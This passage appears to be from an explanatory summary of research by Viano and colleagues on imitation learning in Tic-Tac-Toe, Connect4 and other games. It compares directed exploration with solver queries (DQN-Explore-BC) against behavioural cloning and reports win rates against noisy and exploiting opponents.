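For larger games, Viano and colleagues replace the fixed features with the last hidden layer of a neural network trained to predict how much new information an action will lead to. They call this DQN-Explore-BC, after the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method. A perfect solver serves as the expert and answers the learner's queries.

Tic-Tac-Toe ends in a draw under perfect play and has 765 distinct positions when symmetric ones are counted as the same. Even in this small game, a neural network trained by behavioural cloning remained exploitable. With DQN-Explore-BC, the players could gain almost nothing by switching strategies.

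Connect4 has more than 4 trillion positions, so Viano and colleagues could not calculate exact regret. They instead measured how often the learned first player won, which a perfect first player always does:

| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
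| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The noisy solvers choose moves at random but favour better ones, less strongly at higher noise levels. The approximate best response is designed to exploit gaps in the demonstrations. While it is losing, it plays random moves that don't lose at once, to reach unfamiliar positions. It switches to perfect play as soon as a mistake by the learned player gives it a winning position.

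Behavioural cloning does badly even against weak opponents, because their poor moves lead to positions that don't occur when both sides play perfectly. Querying the solver on these positions helps a lot, but DQN-Explore-BC still fails to win 79% of its games against the approximate best response.

Choosing moves at random is sometimes enough. On a 5×5 grid, it worked slightly better than DQN-Explore-BC's directed exploration. But in another game, an opponent could exploit the learner only after one particular sequence of about eight moves. Random exploration rarely found that sequence, but directed exploration did, and the policy trained on the data it collected could no longer be exploited.
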